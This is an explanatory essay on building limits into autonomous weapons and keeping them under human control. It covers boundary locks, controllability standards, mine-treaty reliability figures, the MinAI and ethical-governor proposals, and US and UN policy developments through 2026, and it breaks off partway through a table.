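# Built-In Limits on Autonomous Weapons and the Difficulty of Keeping Autonomous Systems Under Control

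## What it means to build in a limit and to keep control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the present debate about them. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that finds and destroys enemy radars, has existed since the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the US law and security site Just Security. Since nobody approves each attack, engineers and governments look for other ways to limit what the weapon does. One is built-in enforcement, a mechanism inside the machine that prevents a forbidden action, as opposed to an order, law or contract that forbids it. Another is to make sure a person can intervene while the machine is running.

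An armed drone might be allowed to attack enemy vehicles inside a marked area, such as a rectangle ten kilometres by five, but forbidden ever to fire outside it. The commander can order the crew to observe this limit and punish them if they disobey. The army can also train the crew to launch from the right place, turn the drone back well before the edge, and choose a model that will run out of fuel before it gets far. Or the manufacturer can build the limit into the drone, so that it stores the corners of the rectangle, compares its position with them many times a second, and cuts power to the firing circuit whenever it is outside.

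An order works only on people. If the crew loses radio contact with the drone, the order is still in force but doesn't affect what the drone does next. Training can, because a well-planned launch shapes what happens after contact ends, and some existing weapons depend on this. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on the subject, covers homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. It relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, detects only the targets the operator picked, but procedures can't guarantee this. A built-in limit operates at the moment of firing, whether or not anyone is watching, and works the same way whether the crew is tired or disobedient.

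The lock still works only if someone enters the right coordinates, the drone locates itself correctly, and nobody has removed the lock. The designer also has to settle questions that an order can leave to common sense, such as what "outside" means. It could refer to the drone's position, the point it aims at, or the ground the blast reaches, and a drone hovering just inside the line can hit a house just beyond it. The boundary also doesn't protect anyone within it, so the lock would not stop the drone from attacking a school bus there.

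Draft international rules combine these methods and don't always specify which one to use. Under the *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states should limit such weapons to a defined perimeter and restrict their target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. States should also train operators and give them instructions. A written order could satisfy the perimeter measure, so a state could comply fully with the draft without building a boundary lock into its drones. Two other measures clearly require engineering. The weapon must be unable to change its mission parameters significantly without a human, and either operators must be able to deactivate it in time or it must carry a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

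### Who decides, and when

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre's 2016 study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, sorts all kinds of autonomous systems by what the human operator can do while the system runs.

- A **semi-autonomous** machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval before it goes on.
- A **supervised** machine keeps going unless a human halts it.
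- A **fully autonomous** machine runs with no human able to watch it and step in in time.

People in the field often speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, meaning that the weapon is semi-autonomous, supervised or fully autonomous. Only the last two kinds are autonomous weapons as defined above. Scharre gives the example of two weapons that home on radar signals. The HARM, a missile that a crew fires at a radar, is semi-autonomous, while the Harpy, which circles over a wide area until it finds a radar, is fully autonomous.

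The type of control depends as much on the situation as on the machine. Scharre points out that a household thermostat is fully autonomous while its owner is out, but that one the owner can check and change by phone is supervised while the owner is looking. A supervised drone becomes fully autonomous if an enemy jams its radio link, even though its software has not changed.

Policy can also move a weapon from one type to another. In 2023, the chief executive of Anduril, a US arms manufacturer, said that its Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone but that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security adds that only doctrine and policy restrict some weapons to semi-autonomous use. A new order is enough to lift that restriction, which is the weakness of using orders as a limit.

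All of these definitions are in dispute. In September 2025 the UN group argued over whether "identify" belonged beside "select and engage" in its description of an autonomous weapon, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December draft includes all three verbs, so on a literal reading it no longer covers a weapon that leaves identification to a human. At a UN session in September 2026 the group's chair distinguished between a particular formation that military personnel have picked out and a class of targets from which the system chooses. By that test, the drone in the rectangle is autonomous if its instruction amounts to "any tank in here", even though the boundary limits it.

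A U.S. presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A builder who took that view would have to consider limits on the software that proposes targets as well as on the drone.

### Controllability

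"Control", like "autonomous", is hard to define. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification for AI systems in general, offers a useful definition of controllability as the property that allows a controller to intervene in a system's functioning. To be controllable, a system must both show its state to the controller and change that state by accepting and carrying out the controller's instructions.

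The controller is an authorised human or another external agent. It acts through control points, the parts of the system's interface where a controller can apply control, such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for signals. On the drone these might be the radio receiver that takes an abort command and the safety switch that ground staff set before launch. A controller *engages* control by taking over a set of control points and *disengages* by releasing them. A transfer of control occurs when one controller disengages and another engages. ISO/IEC note that the transfer itself applies no control, so an operator who has just taken over a drone from a colleague has not yet done anything to stop it.

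Control also uses up time, energy and material, and it affects the surroundings. A transfer of control should stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and should interrupt both the machine and the person as little as possible.

The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which Scharre describes, shows how dangerous a transfer of control can be. The airspeed indicators froze in bad weather and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft manually. It was flying normally, and within eleven seconds they had correctly recognized that they had lost the airspeed readings. They then misread the aircraft's behaviour, made a series of errors and stalled it into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre puts part of the blame on poor interfaces and opaque automation. In ISO/IEC's terms, the pilots had engaged control and the aircraft would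 accept their instructions, but they did not receive information about its state in a form they could use.

Intervention is meant to bring the system to a *safe state*, one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, and ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe too. The worst is the out-of-control state, in which the system can't receive or can't execute instructions, for instance because communication has broken down.

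Safety in this sense is different from working properly. ISO/IEC give the example of a credit system that wrongly refuses a loan, which has failed without becoming unsafe. The drone can fail harmlessly too, by refusing to fire at a tank well inside the rectangle. It can also work perfectly and be unsafe, if somebody typed the wrong corner into the map and the rectangle now covers a village. The designer also has to decide what the safe state is, because switching off the engine is a poor choice for an armed drone above a town.

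### Predicting and correcting

A machine may meet both of ISO/IEC's conditions and still escape its operator's control because the operator checked on it too late or did not know what to expect. Scharre therefore defines effective control by what the operator can do. The operator must be able to predict accurately how the system will behave in the environment where it is used, including the conditions under which it will fail, and to correct it when it departs from what was intended.

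An operator who can predict where a system will fail can avoid using it there, which makes failure less likely. If the system fails anyway, correcting it quickly limits the harm, because its damage potential (the harm a failing system can do) grows with the time before anyone stops it.

Even machines that follow fixed rules can be hard to predict. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers failed. Testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Complex systems may behave well under most conditions, so Scharre avoids calling them unpredictable, but nobody can say with confidence where those conditions end. ISO/IEC similarly note that designers of deep learning models, which are large neural networks trained on data, can't determine all of a model's possible outputs in advance, so a model may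 always have states that nobody has identified.

To correct a system, an operator needs time to notice that something is wrong, work out what to do and get the instruction through. In Scharre's example, a steering wheel in a self-driving car is useful when the car is moving slowly and the person behind it is paying attention. At highway speed in dense traffic, with an inattentive driver, he calls it "merely the illusion of control", even though the wheel itself works just as well.

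Compared with these requirements, ISO/IEC's two conditions mostly concern correction, because an operator observes the system's state and changes it after launch. ISO/IEC recommend controllability for systems whose behaviour their makers cannot fully explain or verify, to compensate for weak prediction. This works while the communication link is working. When a fully autonomous weapon is beyond its operator's reach, the operator cannot correct it until the mission ends, so control depends on the operator's prediction before launch and any limits built into the weapon.

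### Two safeguards that can get in each other's way

A built-in limit and a human controller fail for different reasons, so it makes sense to have both. The limit doesn't tire or need a radio link, but it checks only for what its designer thought of. An operator may notice something the designer didn't plan for, such as a school bus near the target, but may also be asleep when needed. The US directive uses each as a fallback. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to break off the attack or get the operator's input before continuing.

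The benefit of combining a boundary lock with an operator depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that the lock fails on one flight in a hundred and the operator misses one in ten of those failures. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail together on one flight in a thousand. But if an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing, which the Department of Defense lists among the causes of failure), the lock compares a wrong position with a correct map and allows the shot. The operator's screen shows the same wrong position inside the rectangle. If every lock failure were of this kind, the operator would catch none of them, and both safeguards would fail together on one flight in a hundred.

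The safeguards can also work against each other. ISO/IEC distinguish between a necessary condition for a change of state, without which the change cannot happen, and a sufficient condition, which brings it about alone. A boundary lock makes being inside the area a necessary condition for firing. If the enemy attacks friendly troops from two hundred metres beyond the line, and the commander has good reason to order the drone to fire, the lock blocks that order just as it would block a mistaken one. Soldiers who have experienced this will ask for an override. But an override makes the human order sufficient again, so the limit is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever can use the override. It also adds a control point that an intruder who gets into the link could exploit.

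A designer can soften the conflict by letting either safeguard stop the weapon alone but requiring both to permit firing. The operator could shrink the rectangle during flight but never enlarge it. This is probably the right default for a weapon, because it can often take a withheld shot later but can't undo a wrong one. The default does have a drawback for the troops beyond the line. The Department of Defense says explicitly that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target, and any armed force that buys such a drone will want to know how often the lock will block a legitimate shot.

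Even a good built-in limit can also make human oversight worse, because people who trust the limit watch the screen less. This tendency is called automation bias, and the UN draft asks states to counter it.

Weapons share this problem with trading programs and driverless cars. People hand over these tasks because they can't specify every action beforehand. A car must brake for a pedestrian nobody foresaw, and a trading program must react to prices that don't exist yet. Each can act faster than a person can understand what it is doing. Scharre's warning that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical weapon also applies to a fleet of cars or many copies of one trading program. The three differ most in how safely they can stop. A trading program can stop sending orders, though its owner may be left holding shares that are losing value. A car that stops in the fast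 lane creates a new hazard, and a weapon that stops in the middle of an attack may leave the people it was defending exposed.

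## Deciding which limits a weapon can be made to keep

A designer can build a limit into a weapon only if the weapon can detect that it is about to break that limit. Some limits depend on quantities the weapon can measure, such as its position, the time since launch, the number of shots it has fired or the frequency of a radar signal. Others depend on objects it has to recognise, such as a tank or a red cross. The hardest depend on judgements about a situation, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, whether a soldier is surrendering, or whether an attack will harm civilians out of proportion to what it gains.

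Designers and commanders often convert one kind of limit into another, as when a commander turns a judgement about harm to children into a ban on attacks within 300 metres of a school. Much of the work of choosing limits is making such conversions, and each one leaves out part of the original limit.

### Limits on what the weapon can measure

A shot counter is the simplest limit, because it needs no information about the outside world. It can disconnect the firing circuit after the fourth release, for example. A timer is nearly as simple, and it also limits distance. A drone that flies at 120 kilometres an hour and disarms itself after fifteen minutes can't attack anything more than 30 kilometres from its launch point in still air, even if its navigation has failed. A tailwind of 40 kilometres an hour raises that to 40 kilometres. A limit on position needs a navigation receiver, which an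 enemy can feed false signals, and a limit based on radar signals depends on what the enemy transmits.

A weapon can measure a radar signal exactly and still attack the wrong target. Suppose a designer allows a radar-homing weapon to attack only radars that transmit near 9.4 gigahertz, with pulses of a certain length and spacing, because the enemy's patrol boats carry such a radar. The receiver can measure these properties far more precisely than a camera can identify a boat. But ordinary marine navigation radars work in that band, and navies buy commercial models too. A fishing boat with the same model produces the same readings, so the weapon can sink it while staying within the limit. A better receiver wouldn't help, because the signal carries no information about who owns the boat. The designer could restrict the weapon to radars that only armed forces use, such as those that guide anti-aircraft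 missiles, or add a limit on area that keeps it away from fishing grounds.

Anyone judging a measured limit should therefore ask how closely the measured quantity tracks what the limit is meant to protect. Position tracks a hospital very well because hospitals don't move. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which was on the US no-strike list, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew took off in a hurry without the list and then mistook the hospital for a nearby building that Afghan forces wanted them to hit. A lock that compared the aim point with the listed coordinates would have prevented the attack, but only if somebody had loaded the list. A designer who took this case seriously would build the gun so that it could not arm without a current list.

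### Limits on what it has to recognise

Software that recognises tanks from images makes more mistakes when more vehicles of other kinds are in view. Suppose it picks out 95% of tanks and mistakes one in a hundred other vehicles for a tank. In a stretch of desert with ten tanks and a hundred other vehicles, it will on average mark 9.5 tanks and one other vehicle. In a town with ten tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, it will on average mark 9.5 tanks and twenty other vehicles, so about two-thirds of the vehicles it marks for attack are not tanks.

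If the software detects a share *d* of *T* tanks and wrongly marks a share *f* of *N* other vehicles as tanks, the expected share of wrong targets is *fN* / (*dT* + *fN*). The software's maker can measure *d* and *f* on a test range, at least roughly, but *T* and *N* depend on where the weapon is used. How often the weapon breaks the limit "attack only tanks" therefore differs between a town and a desert, and a buyer who knows only the accuracy figure can't predict it. The usual remedy is to combine recognition with a measured limit, by confining the weapon to an area with little else that it could mistake for a tank.

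Software that looks for permitted targets, such as tanks, does harm when it reports one that isn't there. A red cross forbids an attack, so the harmful error is failing to detect it. A designer should therefore require strong evidence of a tank before the weapon can attack, but make it hold fire on even weak evidence of a red cross.

A thermal camera may also fail to show a red cross, because it registers heat and the red paint can be the same temperature as the white around it. The rules annexed to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, suggest black primer under the red paint for this reason.

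Even perfect recognition of the emblem would not settle whether an attack is lawful. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays the emblem, so the absence of a cross does not mean the weapon may fire. A hospital can also lose its protection, after a warning, if one side uses it to commit acts harmful to the other, and the emblem on its roof looks the same afterward. A designer can avoid the second problem by making the weapon hold fire at every red cross and leaving people to decide the exceptions.

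### Limits that take judgement

Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Software might detect raised hands, but it will have more trouble with a soldier who lies still beside a rifle. He may be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim, and a drone's camera would show much the same picture in all four cases. Infantry can shout at him and wait, while a drone with eight minutes of battery left has fewer ways to find out which it is.

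Proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, is harder still. A drone might detect an ammunition truck parked beside a block of flats and count nine people within the blast radius. The count could be wrong, because the drone's sensors can't see through walls, but even a correct count wouldn't settle whether the attack is proportionate. Destroying the truck brings a large advantage if it is on its way to a rocket battery that will fire on a city tonight, but only a slight one if it has broken down and the front has moved on. The drone can't sense the difference, which depends on the enemy's plans and the commander's own. Even with all this information, competent commanders could disagree, because the law has no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives.

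The commander can make the judgement beforehand and give the drone a limit on the number of people near the target. At nine o'clock she decides that a truck of this sort is worth attacking if the drone counts no more than two people nearby. By eleven the enemy has unloaded the truck, so destroying it would achieve less, but the drone still applies the limit of two. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be disproportionate, so the judgement has to hold until the weapon strikes.

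This may be the best argument for limits on time and area. They restrict how far conditions can differ from those the commander had in mind. With a fifteen-minute timer, the drone could not have acted at eleven on a decision made at nine. Such limits are no substitute for weighing the value of hitting a truck against the harm to the people in the flats.

### Two treaties about mines

Governments have written built-in limits into treaties before, for much simpler weapons. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 dealt with sea mines that explode on contact with a ship. No mine of the time could distinguish a battleship from a ferry, so the diplomats limited how long mines stayed dangerous. A belligerent could lay unanchored mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the people laying them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings,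 and torpedoes had to become harmless once they had missed. A mechanism of 1907 could detect that an hour had passed, that a cable had gone slack, or that a torpedo had finished its run.

Another article of the convention forbade navies to lay contact mines off an enemy's coast for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping, so any navy that could name a second purpose complied. The technical rules also had gaps. States whose mines did not yet meet them only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the convention applied in a war only if every belligerent had joined it.

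Almost ninety years later, Amended Protocol II (1996) set numerical requirements for the reliability of such mechanisms. The protocol is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. It covers, among other things, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it by exhausting an essential part, such as a battery. With both devices, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

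The protocol doesn't say how reliable the back-up must be by itself, but the figure follows if the two devices fail independently. The chance that both fail is then the product of their failure rates. If the first fails in 10% of mines, the back-up may fail in at most 0.001 / 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%, so it must work at least 99% of the time. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to ten after 120. A manufacturer whose self-destruct device fails in only 2% of mines could use a back-up that fails in 5%. (The calculation ignores mines that destroy themselves late, which would make the back-up's task slightly easier.)

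Two devices in one small casing may well not fail independently. Suppose that in 50 of the 1,000 mines that fail to explode, a broken connection has cut the timer off from the battery. The timer no longer draws current, so the battery lasts beyond 120 days and keeps the fuse working. Those 50 mines stay live, along with about ten of the other 950. That makes about 60 live mines in 10,000, six times the permitted number. A test of the back-up alone, on all 10,000 mines, would still show a failure rate of only about 1.5%. The protocol's combined figure is valuable because it applies to the whole mine and so covers shared faults that separate tests of each device could miss.

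The protocol is weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need self-destruct or self-neutralising devices only "to the extent feasible". States could also declare that they would delay meeting the anti-personnel figures for up to nine years. Many governments concluded that a time limit was the wrong remedy, because a child can set off a mine as easily as a soldier can during its 30 days. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves.

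### Building in only a few clear prohibitions

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a modest use of recognition, which they call "minimally-just AI", or MinAI. Software in the weapon looks for a short list of things it must not attack, such as protected symbols, protected places and basic signs of surrender. If it finds one in the target area, it aborts the attack, even though a human ordered it. It never picks or approves a target. Scholz and Galliott contrast this with a "maximally-just" machine that would also work out which attacks are permissible or even obligatory. The closest thing to such a machine is the ethical governor of the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, which checks each use of lethal force against coded rules from the law of war.

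MinAI is attractive because even mediocre software can do some good. Suppose people order 1,000 attacks, five of which would hit a marked ambulance or hospital by mistake. Software that recognises 60% of the emblems would stop three of those five. If it also detects a red cross that isn't there in 2% of the other attacks, it would abort about twenty lawful ones. Whether preventing three such mistakes is worth aborting twenty lawful attacks depends on how easily the crew can try again. Aborting an attack on a bridge seems to do little harm, but aborting one on a rocket launcher about to fire does more.

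One objection is that an enemy will paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. The law of war prohibits this misuse, but the software can't detect it. If the misuse spreads, commanders will want an override, and crews may start using it out of habit, even against real ambulances. A designer could require a second person to confirm each override and have the weapon record it, which would at least make overrides slow and visible.

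Another objection is automation bias, since crews may take the absence of an abort as clearance. In the example, the software misses two of the five mistaken attacks. If crews checked less carefully and the number of mistaken attacks rose from five to thirteen, the software would miss about five, as many as would have occurred without it.

MinAI also covers little of what goes wrong in war. Most civilians carry no emblem, so the software has nothing to detect when the target is a family in a car or a wedding party. The more serious limitation for autonomous weapons is that MinAI suits weapons whose targets a human has already assigned. A weapon that selects its own targets needs adequate grounds to fire, and a list of prohibitions doesn't supply them. MinAI is probably worth adding to a guided bomb, but it gives little reason to trust an autonomous weapon.

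### What the Pentagon requires, and the order to rewrite it

Directive 3000.09, the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, relies on general design requirements and reviews by senior officials. The Department of Defense must design its weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive contains no failure rates like those for mines, which it excludes from its scope.

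The directive requires a weapon to end an attack or ask its operator for input when it can't keep to the time and area the commander intended. To do this, the weapon needs a clock, a way to find its position, and a stored copy of the intended time and area to check them against. Asking for input also requires a radio link. If the enemy jams that link, the weapon's only remaining option is to end the attack, so designers have to build that ability into every such weapon.

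The directive also requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or an intruder could cause. Operators must get clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Most of these requirements are for measured limits and good controls. The directive leaves judgement to people. Before development, the reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and planned use together account for risks to anyone and anything that isn't a target.

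The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts some weapons from this review, chiefly supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" targets, so an autonomous weapon meant to attack people has to go through the review. The directive doesn't forbid such a weapon, however, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

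National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026 to update the directive. It also ordered annual reviews after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", DefenseScoop reported in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The memorandum's broader aims were to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use.

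There is a reasonable case for revising the requirements often, since a directive from January 2023 predates much of the AI that manufacturers now want to put into weapons. But a weapon can take longer than a year to develop, so if the requirements change every year, its designers may have to meet different ones at the second review than at the first.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons operate within geographical limits, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation. He warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to attacks on US troops, allies and local civilians. After one such incident, the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in the country concerned, so an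 adversary has a motive to cause one.

An adversary that wants an American drone to hit a village in an allied country will look for whichever limit is easiest to defeat, so a failure rate from peacetime tests is a poor guide to how often that limit will fail under attack. Gallego asked the Pentagon to say by June 26 how it was balancing speed against this danger, whether it had briefed its allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who was responsible for preventing civilian harm. He was asking about a text that did not yet exist, so his letter is not evidence that the Pentagon meant to drop any particular safeguard.

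The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new directive, and so which parts of the 2023 text still apply. Anyone designing a weapon to comply with the directive should confirm which version is in force and check three provisions first: the rule that a weapon must break off an engagement or ask its operator when it can't stay within its time and area limits, the protection against tampering, and the two rounds of senior approval.

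Congress could put some of this beyond the Pentagon's power to change. On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft explains what is involved in "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the directive has never clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its operation. The weapon would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and would have to give its controllers adequate data and keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

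The draft mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so it is not hostile to autonomous weapons. Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democratic senator, went further in a separate bill that would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also introduced bills.

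How strictly the rules in the committee's draft would be applied depends partly on funding. The Pentagon office that would have to check whether weapons perform as expected against a capable enemy faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### The Red Cross proposals and the talks in Geneva

In a paper issued in March, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly and those whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would limit the types of target all other autonomous weapons could attack and the duration, area and scale of their use, and would allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Humans would have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time,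 and the weapons would destroy or neutralise themselves where necessary.

Most of these proposals avoid relying on the weapon's judgement. A weapon that never attacks people doesn't have to decide whether someone is surrendering, unless that person is in a vehicle. In August the ICRC specified that permitted targets should be military objectives by nature, such as a tank or a missile launcher. That would exclude a bridge or a farmhouse, which becomes a military objective only because of how somebody uses it, since software can't reliably tell how an object is being used from its appearance. And if no civilians are present, the weapon doesn't have to count them, as it would beside the block of flats.

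The rule about civilians is the most demanding of these limits, because the weapon can't be relied on to detect whether civilians are present. Someone has to choose a place without civilians and check whether it stays that way. That may be feasible at sea or in the desert, but in a town the rule amounts to a ban, so armed forces that expect to fight in towns will resist it.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reached a similar list in a 2020 study published with the ICRC, which sorts the measures into three groups. Some restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets, range and running time or by adding fail-safe devices. Others control the surroundings with measures such as barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. The rest keep a person supervising the weapon and able to intervene. The grouping helps designers choose where to apply a limit. If software can't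 tell soldiers from civilians at a border post, a fence that keeps civilians out may protect them better than improved software would.

Governments have moved slowly towards such rules. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text came from the CCW's expert group, whose earlier draft contained the measures on perimeter, duration and number of engagements. By then more than 70 states had backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch thought that the final report left out some of the progress but was good enough to start from, as it wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In August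 the ICRC had also supported the draft's elements but insisted that a treaty would need several more.

A conference of the CCW's member states made the decision in Geneva in November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. On November 21 the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

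*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his account is not neutral, but he follows the wording closely. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

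The removal of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" from the experts' mandate may matter more to designers than the change of verb. The phrase describes the Red Cross approach of banning some weapons and limiting the rest. The experts can still write such rules, but their mandate no longer commits them to doing so.

Almost nobody in Geneva disputes that the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree over whether it is enough. Russia maintains that the law already governs these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Most participating governments replied that the people who wrote the law did not have automated targeting in mind. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding agreement. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate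 mandate to negotiate one.

From a designer's point of view, the majority has the better argument on one point. Distinction and proportionality define what a commander must achieve, but they don't specify how many hours a weapon may stay armed or how often its self-destruct device may fail. The mine protocol sets limits of this kind, at least for mines. The opponents' best practical argument is that figures go out of date, and that a treaty without the main military powers would not cover many of the weapons that worry people most. A non-binding text could also contain figures, and a government could put them into its contracts without waiting for others. SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard regards the argument over a binding treaty as something of a distraction and, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, called for a more nuanced approach to governing these weapons.

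Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Landmines are a precedent. Governments that found Amended Protocol II too weak began separate talks within months and had the Mine Ban Convention ready for signature by the end of 1997. Most of the world's states joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

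## The ethical governor: checking each use of force against the law of war

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is software that blocks a robot's proposed use of lethal force if that use would break coded rules. The rules come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and at whom a force may fire on a particular mission. Unlike MinAI, the governor is meant for a weapon that selects its own targets, so it must also find a positive reason to fire, then choose a weapon and a point from which to release it.

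The ethical governor is named after the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the robot's controller and its weapons, and an engineer could in principle add it to an existing robot. His team at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office, and ran it in simulation.

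### Why a robot might do better than a soldier

Arkin claims that a robot could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect it to behave perfectly. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It has no fear or anger. It may come to have better sensors than a person, and it can combine information from many sources faster. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report any abuses it observed.

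His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Some 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Among soldiers, 45% did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant, and among marines the figure was 60%. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

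The survey supports Arkin's view that soldiers often fall short of the law and that anger is part of the reason, but it isn't evidence that a machine would do better. A drone won't beat a prisoner in anger, but it may mistake a man carrying a pipe for one carrying a rifle, which most soldiers at close range would not. Arkin himself lists the unsolved problems, including turning treaties into a form a machine can use and telling combatants from noncombatants. Armed forces may also not want a governor, since a robot that waits until it is sure will sometimes be destroyed while waiting. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that a governor may work against the interests of the armed force that owns the robot.

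### How the prototype reaches a decision

The prototype handles each proposed attack in the same order.

1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. An evidence generator turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into logical statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts them to a shared store called the blackboard, and does this afresh for every proposal.
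3. The governor fetches the active constraints and tests the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. If no prohibition applies, the governor tests the obligations. At least one must apply, or the robot may not fire.
5. The governor searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians.
6. A final component, the lethality permitter, either lets the attack go ahead or suppresses it. After a suppression the robot resumes its mission, and its planning software learns which constraint blocked the attack.

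The robot must also have identified the target with enough certainty before any of these tests count. Each identification has a certainty score, and people set the minimum score before the mission.

The fourth step requires an obligation to attack, even though an attack that breaks no rule is already lawful. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission is not enough, because a robot free to attack anything not forbidden could fire at targets that nobody had considered. If the robot needs an obligation, somebody must first have written down what it should attack, and that person can be held to account. The drawback is that the robot can't show mercy, because it fires whenever an obligation applies, no prohibition does, and the expected harm is acceptable.

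Each constraint is a small record. The rule about cemeteries and other cultural sites looks like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
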